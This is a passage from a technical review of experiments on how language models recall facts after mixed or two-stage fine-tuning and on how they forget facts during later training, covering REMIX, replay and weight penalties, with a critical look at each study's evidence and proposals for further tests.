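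Two further tests support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear map predicted the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, but it worked much less well for two-step questions. When the top four layers shared weights with the bottom four, so that both could perform the same lookups, the model succeeded on all types of two-step question. In this small model, a fact could be in the lower layers and still be unavailable for the second step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that storing facts in lower layers makes them freely usable.

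Earlier training also affects whether plain statements generalise. Feng and colleagues invented a rule that linked cities to animals, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" implications, or both together, could later infer the implications of new "dax" facts. Models that learned the implications first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences.

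The ability to draw these conclusions was partly separable from the facts. Feng and colleagues took the weight changes from the implication stage and added them to a model trained on different "dax" facts. The average rank of the animals implied by that model's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. It improved only to 8.38 when the added changes came from a model trained on the implications without first learning the facts.

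## Mixing statements with questions during fine-tuning

A language model can recite a biography word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li measured this gap in GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

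After pretraining, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies over 99% of the time. Fine-tuning could then teach them nearly all the answers about the first half of the people, but their accuracy on the second half was only 9.7%. When the researchers instead mixed the biographies with the questions from the start, accuracy on the second half was 86.6%.

Forgetting doesn't explain the failure. The results were barely better with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights in place. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times failed too. What did help was more varied biographies:

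| Biographies used in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half |
| --- | --- |
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

So training in two stages can work even better than mixing, provided that the biographies vary enough.

### Reading a fact at the person's name

In a fixed-order biography, the birth date, birth city, university and major always come before the employer, and the model can use any of them to predict it. The birth date and city alone identify more than 99% of the people, because there are about 13 million possible combinations. The model can therefore learn that someone born in Princeton on a certain day works for Meta without linking Meta to the person's name, which is all that a question gives. If the sentences come in a new order each time, the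 name is the only clue that always comes before the employer.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with two kinds of probe, which they applied before training the model on any questions. Both probes took the last layer's vector as input, with the model frozen except for a small adjustment to its embeddings.

One probe predicted each fact from several points in the biography. For models trained on one fixed biography per person, it identified the employer about 2% of the time, no better than guessing, until the token just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. For models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it identified all six facts almost perfectly before the first one appeared.

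The other probe took only the person's name as input. Its accuracy closely tracked how well each model later answered questions, so it predicted which facts the model would be able to recall after fine-tuning.

A linear probe can also predict which known facts help a model infer new ones. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that how easily a probe could read a fact before fine-tuning predicted this better than whether the model recalled the fact. This readability remained predictive after controlling for recall and for how common the subject was.

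These results show the token position at which a fact becomes available, but not which layer stores it. Allen-Zhu and Li read only the last layer, so the weights that supplied the fact could be in any layer.

### How other people's data changes what a model learns

During mixed training, the models first learned to answer the training questions, then learned the biographies of the same people. They later learned the biographies of everyone else and began to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for an exam from past papers. In their main runs, 80% of the training tokens came from questions, and a larger share of questions generally gave better results.

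This order suggests why mixing works. A question contains only the person's name, so to answer questions about the first half of the people, the model has to link their facts to their names. It then seems to use the same kind of link for people whose questions it has never seen.

Varied biographies of other people have a similar effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Each of the original people still had a single biography, with its sentences in random order. Accuracy on questions about them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not solve the problem, so the extra data had to resemble the biographies.

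This is direct evidence that the mixture matters. The text about the original people was the same in both runs, but the model learned their facts in a usable form only when the other data was suitable.

### The same comparison in pretrained models

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined models' internals to find out why mixing helps. They fine-tuned three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them. They trained one version of each model on all the biographies first and then on the questions, and another version on both together. Each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, the setup in which Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage models did badly.

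A shorter version of the paper gives the accuracy for the 5,000 people whose questions the models had not seen. Zhang and colleagues list the facts in the order in which they appear in the biographies:

| Fact | Llama-3.2 3B, two stages | Llama-3.2 3B, mixed | Pythia 2.8B, two stages | Pythia 2.8B, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 57.3% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% | 61.4% |
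| University | 21.7% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 58.3% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% | 19.7% | 24.2% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% | 10.5% | 48.9% |

Mixing raised average accuracy by more than 38 points in both models. Llama could still complete the biographies with 97.2% accuracy after two-stage training and 97.4% after mixing, so the two-stage version had not simply forgotten them.

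The amount of training probably doesn't explain the gap either. The mixed version of Llama had about 46% more weight updates, but the two-stage version used larger batches in its question stage. If each biography or question counts as one example in a batch, both versions trained on a similar number of examples, about 338,000 with mixing and 321,000 in two stages.

In the two-stage Llama, accuracy falls steadily from the birth date to the employer. This fits the idea that the model relies on the earlier sentences, since later facts have more sentences before them. Blood type is an exception, perhaps because it has only eight possible values and the model can often guess it.

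### Comparing a statement with a question inside the model

Zhang and colleagues propose that recall succeeds when a biography and a question produce similar internal vectors. For a person's job, they tested this as follows:

1. Give the model the biography up to the job and, separately, the question about the job.
2. Save a late vector from each run, just before the model extracts the answer. In Llama, they used layer 26 of 28, before its feed-forward part.
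3. Keep only the directions that matter for recall, to remove differences such as formatting.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A threshold on this similarity separated most of the successful answers from the failures. For jobs, the similarity was above the threshold for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training.

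However, this result follows partly from how the researchers chose the directions in the third step. They looked for directions in which the difference between the two vectors was consistent when the model's answer could be read correctly, and varied widely when it could not. A measure fitted to separate successes from failures will tend to separate them. The 76% and 20% are also very close to the model's accuracy on job questions, 74.5% and 19.1%, so they add little to the test scores. Choosing the directions without using the outcomes would make the comparison more informative.

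Their second measure uses a probe that they trained to read answers from the question vectors. They applied the same probe to the biography vectors and calculated

Failure ratio = (A_biography − A_question) / A_biography

Here A is the probe's accuracy. If the probe reads the right job from 90% of the biography vectors but only 18% of the question vectors, the ratio is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the facts it can read from the biography vectors are not readable from the question vectors. The ratio was low after mixed training and high after two-stage training.

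Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that mismatched vectors make recall fail, because the probe stays the same and only the vectors differ. But they didn't change anything inside the model. By layer 26 of 28, the model has done most of its computation, so the probe failing to read the job from the question's vector is almost the same event as the model failing to answer the question, and the comparison can't show that one caused the other.

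Researchers could test the claim by copying the vector at the person's name, at an early or middle layer, from the mixed version of Llama into the two-stage version. This could work because both versions started from the same pretrained weights. If the two-stage version then answered correctly, its earlier failure would be due to its own vector at the name.

### The question's wording is not the main problem

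In the shorter paper, Zhang and colleagues narrow down the explanation by replacing the long biography with a single statement that contains only the name and the start of the sentence about the job. The probe's accuracy on these short statements was within 10 percentage points of its accuracy on questions, even in the two-stage model. That model therefore also does poorly on plain statements when the rest of the biography is missing.

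Zhang and colleagues report another result consistent with this in the full paper, where they trained classifiers to identify the job from different parts of the biography. Using the name and the start of the job sentence, the classifiers reached 81.6% of the accuracy they had with the full preceding text in the mixed version of Llama, compared with 47.8% in the two-stage version. Accuracy was also much higher with the start of the job sentence than with the name alone.

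The paper describes the benefit of mixing as "format-invariant" recall, meaning recall that works for both statements and questions. These tests suggest more specifically that mixing teaches the model to recall the job without the three sentences that normally come before it.

### Do the two kinds of text push the model in the same direction?

To explain how the vectors become similar, Zhang and colleagues compared gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the vector the opposite way. If the biography and the question have similar gradients, training moves their vectors towards the same target.

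In mixed training, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was about 0.8 to 1.0 for people whose facts the model later recalled. In two-stage training, the gradients were dissimilar during the biography stage. Their similarity jumped when the questions began but stayed below 0.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similar gradients make the vectors similar, which makes recall possible.

The order could also be the reverse. Their analysis assumes that the model turns the late vector almost directly into output probabilities, and in that case the gradient is

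g = W_U(p − y)

where p contains the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Two vectors that lead to the same predictions for the same answer must then have the same gradient. Similar vectors would therefore produce similar gradients, even if something else had made the vectors similar. The measured people also never had their questions in the training data, so the question gradients in this comparison never updated the model. They show how the model would respond to such a question, which is useful, but they are not part of the training that they are supposed to explain.

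### Weights that both kinds of text update

The strongest causal test changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the biographies and the questions each influenced every weight, selected the 100 million most influenced by each, and called the weights on both lists shared. The test then had three steps:

1. Find a small set of fine-tuned weights that recovers most of the model's recall when the rest return to their pretrained values.
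2. Reset all the shared weights to their pretrained values and search again, using only the other weights.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two sets.

In the mixed version of Llama, excluding the shared weights lowered accuracy by 58.2 points, although they were only 0.47 million of the 5.08 million weights in the original set. In the two-stage version, excluding the 0.38 million shared weights lowered accuracy by 27.6 points.

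This is good evidence that recall depends on the shared weights, because the second search could have found a substitute for them but didn't. It is weaker evidence that they explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the mixed version had only about 24% more of them and the two-stage version's accuracy had much less room to fall. If these losses are comparable with the main test scores, the shared weights account for nearly the same share of recall after mixed training (about 78%) as after two-stage training (about 77%).

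The researchers estimated each weight's influence from data on only 20 people because the calculation takes a lot of computing, so the lists may be imprecise. Because the test compares numbers of weights, not layers, it also doesn't show whether mixing moved the facts to earlier or later layers.

### Two stages can work

Learning facts first and questions later can work, which is evidence against the lack of joint training being the main problem. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 invented facts for each of five relations, using a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 epochs, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary prompts about these facts. The researchers then trained it for one epoch on 50 of the facts for each relation, using a single ordinary wording. Accuracy on the remaining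 facts rose to 76%.

More memorisation in the first stage made the second stage work better. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after 3 epochs of memorisation and 98% after 20.

The difference from the biographies probably comes from the text before the answer. In these short statements, that text contains only the subject and a token for the relation, which is much the same information a question provides. The model therefore can't learn to rely on a birth date or a university that the question will leave out. When Wu and colleagues removed the token and trained on pairs of names alone, the second stage no longer generalised.

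Results on real text also suggest that training on statements and questions together isn't essential. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia articles about 2023 films. They used 1,720 articles, along with questions about them, to teach the model how to answer, and tested it on questions about 256 other articles.

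| Order of training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| All articles, then the other articles' questions | 30.3% |
| The same, with the test articles repeated during the question stage | 30.2% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% |
| Other articles mixed with their questions, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Other articles' questions, then these mixed with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% |

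Repeating the test articles made no difference, which is further evidence against forgetting. The two best results came from models that had finished training on questions before they saw the test articles. These models seem to learn from the other articles how people will ask for facts, and then to store new facts in a form that suits those questions. This resembles the effect of celebrities on everyone else in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

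The amount of preparation also mattered, so the comparison between mixing and questions first is not exact. With one epoch of preparation instead of three, the 45.4% result fell to 33.3%, below the result for mixing everything.

Two-stage training also did less badly here than in models trained from scratch. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already learned to answer questions from its pretraining data. This could also explain why Zhang and colleagues' two-stage Llama scored 35.9% while Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage models scored 9.7%.

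### Stored differently or only reached differently?

Zhang and colleagues say that mixed training makes stored facts easier to retrieve rather than storing more of them. This is true of the biographies as text, since both versions of the model can complete them, but it may not be true of the facts as triples.

The key-value picture of memory shows why. Suppose a key has two components, one for the name and relation and one for the earlier sentences. A model trained on fixed biographies might store a job v under the key (0.28, 0.96), which relies mostly on the earlier sentences. The full biography matches this key and returns v at full strength. A question supplies only the name and relation, (1, 0), and returns 0.28v, which values from other facts can easily outweigh. If mixed training stores the same job under (0.96, 0.28), the question returns 0.96v.

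Both memories hold the job, possibly in the same layer, but their weights differ because each model learned to associate the job with something different. Under this explanation, the models differ in how they can access the fact because they store it differently, even if they store it in the same place. Allen-Zhu and Li's probing results fit this explanation well, although no experiment has identified such keys in their models.

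The same ambiguity affects estimates of which facts large models encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia text leading up to it, typically about 100 words. A two-stage model that can only complete biographies would pass the equivalent test. Some of the facts that frontier models encode but can't recall may therefore be linked more strongly to a passage than to their subject. When the models reasoned before answering, however, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly.

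Fine-tuning on questions can itself reduce factual accuracy. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on questions about either well-known or little-known facts. Models trained on little-known facts were significantly less accurate afterwards than those trained on well-known ones, even when they had seen all the facts in pretraining. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that training on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer. A model that already has weak links between names and facts may therefore learn to rely on names even less.

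*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result for simple models. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it has to cover enough of the ways the pretraining data expressed the relations. If the model sees each fact in more forms during pretraining, it needs fewer questions during fine-tuning. With too little coverage, the model still stores the facts but can't retrieve them to answer questions.

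None of these experiments tests whether facts end up in different layers after mixed training than after two-stage training. The layer resets that Zhang, Li and Wu used on narrative and referencing text could test this. If resetting the same layers lowered accuracy in both models, mixing would have changed how the model links a fact to its subject without moving the fact to different layers.

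## Mixing unrelated text into fine-tuning to prevent forgetting

The biography experiments mixed facts with the kind of questions the model would later have to answer. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) instead mixed facts with unrelated text, including strings of random words, and found that models often retained the facts much better after later training. They call the method REMIX (Random and Generic Data Mixing) and suggest that it works partly by moving facts to earlier layers.

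### How much a second stage of training destroys

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and had two stages. In stage 1, the model trained on 2,000 facts until it answered all of them correctly. In stage 2, it trained on a different dataset. Chen and colleagues then asked for the original facts again, using the same prompts and counting only exact matches. They did this with three sets of facts:

- Random pairs, such as the key e6395973 and the value 8219acf2.
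- PopQA questions about little-known subjects, such as who wrote *New Lands* (Charles Fort).
- TriviaQA questions, such as which city David Soul comes from (Chicago).

They used only PopQA and TriviaQA questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand.

Without mixing, training on a second set of facts reduced accuracy on the first set from 100% to an average of 13.5% for the random pairs, 47.0% for PopQA and 39.8% for TriviaQA. Training on conversations, code and maths instead reduced it less, to 38.9% for the random pairs, 58.4% for PopQA and 57.9% for TriviaQA.

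The results behind these averages vary widely. Training on the fact dataset LAMA left only 2% to 8% of the original facts, while training on WebQA, another fact dataset, left 34% to 73%. Two sets of maths problems differed even more. The model could still give 87.6% of the TriviaQA answers after training on one set, but only 9.4% after training on the other. Chen and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in many ways besides whether they contain facts, so the kind of data explains only part of the forgetting.

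Stage 2 was also harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to cause as much forgetting as possible, so they trained the model until it reproduced nearly all of the new examples.

### Random words first, general text second

REMIX adds two unrelated passages for every training example. One type is a list of 50 random words, which the prompt asks the model to memorise and the response repeats. Since the words are already in the prompt, the model can copy them without storing anything. The other type comes from Knowledge Pile, a collection of general text. The prompt gives the start of a passage, and the response continues it.

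The table shows average accuracy on the stage 1 facts after stage 2. "Other data" means conversations, code and maths.

| Mixed into stage 1 / stage 2 | Random pairs, then facts | PopQA, then facts | TriviaQA, then facts | Random pairs, then other data | PopQA, then other data | TriviaQA, then other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing / nothing | 13.5% | 47.0% | 39.8% | 38.9% | 58.4% | 57.9% |
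| Random words / nothing | 28.8% | 53.7% | 51.0% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| General text / nothing | 8.4% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 52.2% | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| Nothing / random words | 2.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 28.8% | 65.6% | 60.6% |
| Nothing / general text | 27.8% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 29.8% | 72.2% | 56.3% |
| Random words / general text | 53.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% | 60.8% | 73.8% | 62.0% |

(For PopQA with random words in stage 1, the paper gives an average of 72.2% after other data, but its five scores average 74.2%.)

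When stage 2 consists of facts, mixing in random words helps in stage 1 but hurts in stage 2, and general text does the reverse. Mixing random words into stage 1 and general text into stage 2 raised accuracy on the random pairs from 13.5% to 53.2%.

For PopQA and TriviaQA, mixing general text into stage 2 alone worked slightly better than also mixing random words into stage 1, so nearly all of the benefit for these more realistic facts came from stage 2. Mixing in both stages was clearly necessary only for the random pairs.

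The pattern changed when stage 2 contained other data. Mixing in stage 1 then gave the best result for all three sets of facts, and general text was the better choice for PopQA and TriviaQA. For the random pairs, adding general text to stage 2 reduced the benefit of random words in stage 1 from 77.9% to 60.8%. The best choice for stage 1 depends on what the model will learn later. General text in stage 1 preserved 82.2% of the PopQA facts when stage 2 contained other data, but only 17.5% when it contained more facts.

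REMIX also triples the number of training examples in each stage where it adds text, and the experiments don't include a control with an equal amount of extra training on the original data. But extra training alone can't explain the results, because the two kinds of text add the same number of passages and often have opposite effects. The choice of general text seems to matter less, since scientific papers and ordinary web pages worked about as well as Knowledge Pile on the random pairs.

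Chen and colleagues also tried a third stage with the random pairs. In every combination they tested, REMIX kept accuracy at least 30 percentage points higher than training without mixing.

### Replay and penalties on change

An obvious alternative to REMIX is to replay some of the original facts in stage 2. Chen and colleagues report that replaying 10% of the random pairs gives 41.6% accuracy after training on more facts, compared with 53.2% for REMIX. But the replay figure averages only three of the four fact datasets included in the REMIX figure. On those three, REMIX reaches 67.4%, so its advantage is larger than in the paper's comparison.

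The next table uses only those three datasets. The REMIX row has random words in stage 1 and general text in stage 2.

| Method | Random pairs | PopQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mixing | 17.8% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Replay of 10% of the facts | 41.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| REMIX | 67.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on changing weights | 27.3% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Penalty on changing predictions | 17.5% | 40.7% | 38.9% |

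After fine-tuning on conversations, code or maths, replay instead preserved more than REMIX. Replaying 10% of the earlier data preserved 83.9% of the random pairs, 96.0% of the PopQA facts and 94.4% of the TriviaQA facts, compared with 77.9%, 82.2% and 77.8% for the best version of REMIX on each set. Replaying just 1%, or 20 facts, preserved 92.7% of the PopQA facts and 81.8% of the TriviaQA facts, more than any version of REMIX.

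The replay runs also had different baselines from the main results. For TriviaQA followed by other data, accuracy without replay was 71.4% in the replay runs and 57.9% in the main results. Replay added 23 points to its baseline and the best version of REMIX added 20 to its own, so much of the apparent gap between them could come from the baselines. For the random pairs, the baselines were nearly equal, at 40.1% and 38.9%, and replay still did better than REMIX.

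The first penalty in the table is Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC). It estimates how important each weight θᵢ is to the old task and adds a cost for moving it away from its old value θᵢ*:

L = L_new + (k/2) Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here ωᵢ is the importance of the weight and k sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues say they estimated importance from the current batch of training data. In stage 2, that batch contains the new data, so the penalty may have protected the wrong weights. Estimating importance from the stage 1 facts would have made a fairer baseline.

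Wang and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis of continual fact learning that penalizing changes to important weights slows forgetting but hardly changes where training ends up, because the penalty would have to mark nearly every relevant weight as important. In their experiments with one such penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the model forgot more slowly but eventually lost as many old facts as it did without the penalty. Replay, which keeps old facts in the training data, changes where training ends up, because the model can lower its loss only by fitting both old and new facts.

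### Can other text replace the original data?

Replay requires the old data, which developers of open models often don't have. No one seems to have published a replication of REMIX, but several later experiments tested whether text other than the old data can also prevent forgetting.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why general text helps. If a share p of the training data comes from pretraining text, the loss becomes

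L_mix = (1 − p)L_finetuning + pL_pretraining

The second term keeps the model good at predicting general text, but that text contains little that would directly protect the facts in REMIX. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 1.3% of the entity pairs in the PopQA and TriviaQA facts appeared in their general text, and the random pairs shouldn't appear in it at all.

The training objective used on the mixed-in text can matter as much as the text itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured what it forgot on three tests of science and general knowledge. They didn't have Llama's pretraining data, so they mixed in text from another model's training set. Training Llama to predict the next token of that text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone. When they instead penalised changes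 to Llama's own predictions on the same text, forgetting almost disappeared. They suggest that next-token training forces the model to learn a new kind of text, while the penalty only discourages it from changing.

Their penalty worked equally well on text that Llama generated itself. They gave the model only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) also mixes unprompted samples into fine-tuning.

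Self-generated text has to include the facts it is meant to preserve, though. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on biographies, then on an equal mix of new people's biographies and self-generated text. When they generated that text by prompting the model with random snippets of the new biographies, the model later predicted the first token of an old fact correctly only 19% of the time. Choosing snippets that received a lot of attention raised this to 56%. A few thousand facts are a tiny part of what a model can write about, so unprompted samples may preserve its general abilities but omit most of those facts.

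General data doesn't always help preserve broader abilities either. *CapTrack* (2026) removed general data from the mixtures used to train models on legal text and found that the data had reduced forgetting of some abilities but increased forgetting of others. The effect also depended on the model and the training method.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) confirms that mixing in a larger share of old data reduces forgetting but limits what the model learns from the new data. It proposes replaying more of the categories that the model is forgetting most. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, choose the share by training small add-ons to the model on the old and new data, then blending them in different proportions to predict the effect of each mixture. When they trained models on five sources in turn, this worked better than a fixed 10% of old data and nearly as well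 as retraining on everything, with up to 66% less computation.

Replay also has limits when later training is harsh. In one stress test of a model trained on worked solutions, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that a small dose of replay reduced the accuracy loss from 72.9 points to 39.6. That experiment concerned reasoning, but Chen and colleagues found a similar limit after training on LAMA, where 10% replay preserved only 13% of the random pairs.

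The setup in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) is closer to mixing in stage 1. Models with 135 million parameters retained more of what they learned from post-training data after further fine-tuning when some of that data had been included in pretraining. This also supports the idea that earlier mixing can make learning more durable, but the added text was the material to be retained rather than unrelated text.

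### Mistral, known facts and general ability

REMIX worked less well in Mistral-7B. With random words in stage 1 and general text in stage 2, accuracy changed as follows:

| Stage 1 facts | Stage 2 | No mixing | REMIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs | Facts | 15.0% | 43.5% |
| PopQA | Facts | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| Random pairs | Other data | 16.8% | 57.0% |
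| PopQA | Other data | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| TriviaQA | Other data | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Mixing helped a lot on the random pairs, but PopQA gained less than 8 points in one case and lost 5 in the other, and TriviaQA didn't improve. Chen and colleagues point out that Mistral forgot much less even without mixing, so mixing had less forgetting to prevent.

A probable reason is that they trained Mistral with a learning rate one-fifth of Llama's. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate in fine-tuning reduces forgetting, although training takes more steps. Training Llama at Mistral's rate would show how much of REMIX's benefit remains at that lower rate. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral still lost most of the random pairs.

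Chen and colleagues also tested facts that Llama already knew before any fine-tuning. They trained it directly on the data normally used in stage 2, with or without general text. Averaging their scores gives:

| Known facts | Fine-tuning data | No mixing | General text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | Facts | 30.3% | 51.6% |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 25.9% | 54.6% |
| PopQA | Other data | 24.4% | 10.9% |
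| TriviaQA | Other data | 36.6% | 18.1% |

Mixing in general text roughly doubled retention when the model was learning new facts, but halved it when the model was learning conversations, code or maths. The other three kinds of mixed text also lowered average retention after the model learned conversations, code and maths. Some individual datasets were exceptions. For example, mixing web pages into one set of programming problems raised accuracy on the known TriviaQA facts from 21.9% to 56.9%.

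The paper also reports that REMIX better preserves general ability, based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores were 17.5% to 19.0% without mixing and 21.5% to 27.0% with REMIX. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so all of these models score near or below chance, and the differences are weak evidence about general ability. They may only reflect how often the models still name one of the four options.

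The models also did not become much better at using the facts. In one test, the prompt named two keys and asked for the value of the first. After training on a second set of facts, accuracy on this test was 0.7% without mixing and 11.2% with REMIX.

### The gradient argument

Chen and colleagues explain REMIX by comparing gradients. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on the stage 1 facts and g_B the gradient on the stage 2 data. One training step on the new data, with learning rate η, changes the loss on the old facts by approximately

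ΔL_A ≈ −η g_A·g_B

If the gradient on the old facts, g_A, and the gradient on the new examples, g_B, point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and training on the new examples raises the loss on the old facts. With two unrelated passages for every new example, all weighted equally, the combined gradient is g_B/3 + 2g_M/3, where g_M is the gradient on the unrelated passages. Suppose g_A·g_B is −0.6 and g_A·g_M is 0.3. Training on the new examples alone raises the old loss by about 0.6η, where η is the learning rate. With mixing, the dot product of g_A and the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so to a first approximation the old loss doesn't change.

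For stage 1, they argue that unrelated text moves the model to a point where the later gradients are less opposed. They derive these conditions mathematically but report no measurements of the gradients.

The argument has a problem because stage 1 leaves almost no gradient on the old facts. For PopQA and TriviaQA, training stopped when the loss fell below 0.0001, at which point the model gives a single-token answer a probability of at least 99.99%. The derivation assumes training has converged, both with and without mixing. In that case, g_A is close to zero in both models, and its angle to g_B makes almost no difference to the first step.

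A more complete approximation includes curvature:

ΔL_A ≈ g_A·d + ½dᵀH_A d

Here d is the total change in the weights and H_A is the Hessian, a matrix describing how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction. At a minimum of the loss, the first term is zero, so the damage depends on how far the weights move in directions where the loss curves steeply. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) all use this reasoning to design training methods that reduce forgetting.

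*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the slope and curvature terms in small image classifiers, 20 steps into training on a second task. When the model had learned the first task well, the slope accounted for 25% to 35% of the estimated damage when forgetting was slow and 10% to 12% when it was fast. When the model had only half learned the first task, those shares rose to 57% and 23%, respectively. The facts in REMIX are an extreme case of a well-learned task, so curvature should matter more there, although nobody seems to have measured it.

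Even the curvature of the loss at the end of stage 1 may not be enough to predict forgetting. Suppose only two tokens compete and the right one leads by 9.2 points, which gives it a probability of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0001. If stage 2 reduces that lead by 10 points, the wrong token leads by 0.8 and the loss rises to about 1.17. The initial slope predicts an increase of only 0.001, and adding the curvature raises the prediction to 0.006. The loss is almost flat at the start because the right token's lead is large, and it becomes steep only once most of that lead is gone.

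Gradients could therefore matter later in stage 2, after the loss on the old facts has begun to rise. Other experiments provide some evidence for this. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models to classify texts by sentiment and then by topic, recalculating the gradient on the sentiment task during the topic training. The slope at the start of an update predicted most of the large increases in sentiment loss that they sampled, while curvature made some of them worse. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) also found that the gradients of an old and a new task pointed in opposite directions at the start of training on the new task.

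Ruscio and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on the optimiser. Common optimisers combine the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. In their experiments, the current gradient of the new task tended to protect the old answers, while the earlier gradients in the average tended to damage them. The one-step argument for REMIX does not account for the effect of earlier gradients.

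REMIX predicts that mixing in stage 1 helps most when the text is unrelated to both datasets, but its results only partly match this. Random words did better when stage 2 trained on more facts, which fits the prediction. When stage 2 trained on conversations, code or maths, general text did better for both PopQA and TriviaQA. Measuring g_A·g_B and the curvature term throughout stage 2, with and without mixing, would be a much stronger test.

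### Lost facts or blocked recall?

Chen and colleagues infer from the replay results that the model still stored associations it could not retrieve. Replaying only 20 of the random pairs during fine-tuning on conversations, code and maths raised average accuracy from 40.1% to 73.9%. Those 20 pairs account for at most 1 percentage point of the gain, and because the pairs are random, the model could not have worked out the others from them.

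Replay might also have prevented the other pairs from being overwritten. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could let the model forget the pairs, then train it briefly on 20 of them and test the rest. If the model could then recall the others, it must have kept them.

Either way, the 20 pairs seem to protect something that all the pairs share, possibly the habit of answering a key with a bare string of eight characters. After training on conversations, a model might start its answer with a friendly sentence, and an exact-match test would count the fact as forgotten.

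Ruscio and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their classification experiments. They split the probability of the right answer into two factors:

P(right answer) = P(right answer, given that it is one of the old answers) × P(any old answer)

The second factor fell in all 18 of their runs, but the models usually got better at telling the old answers apart. In three runs with Pythia-410M, accuracy fell to zero when the model could choose any token, but it still ranked the right one of the two old answers higher 63% to 81% of the time. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* likewise attributes some apparent forgetting to lost alignment with the old task rather than lost knowledge.

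This could explain part of REMIX's benefit after training on conversations, code and maths. If random words or general text teach the model in stage 1 that different prompts require different kinds of response, learning a new kind in stage 2 may interfere less with the old one. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. One could measure how much of the loss is a change in response style by ranking the right value against only the other 1,999 values, ignoring any other text the model might write.

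This explanation fits the results after training on a second set of facts less well, because PopQA and TriviaQA require much the same style of short answer as the new facts. In those cases, interference between the facts themselves seems a more likely cause of the forgetting.

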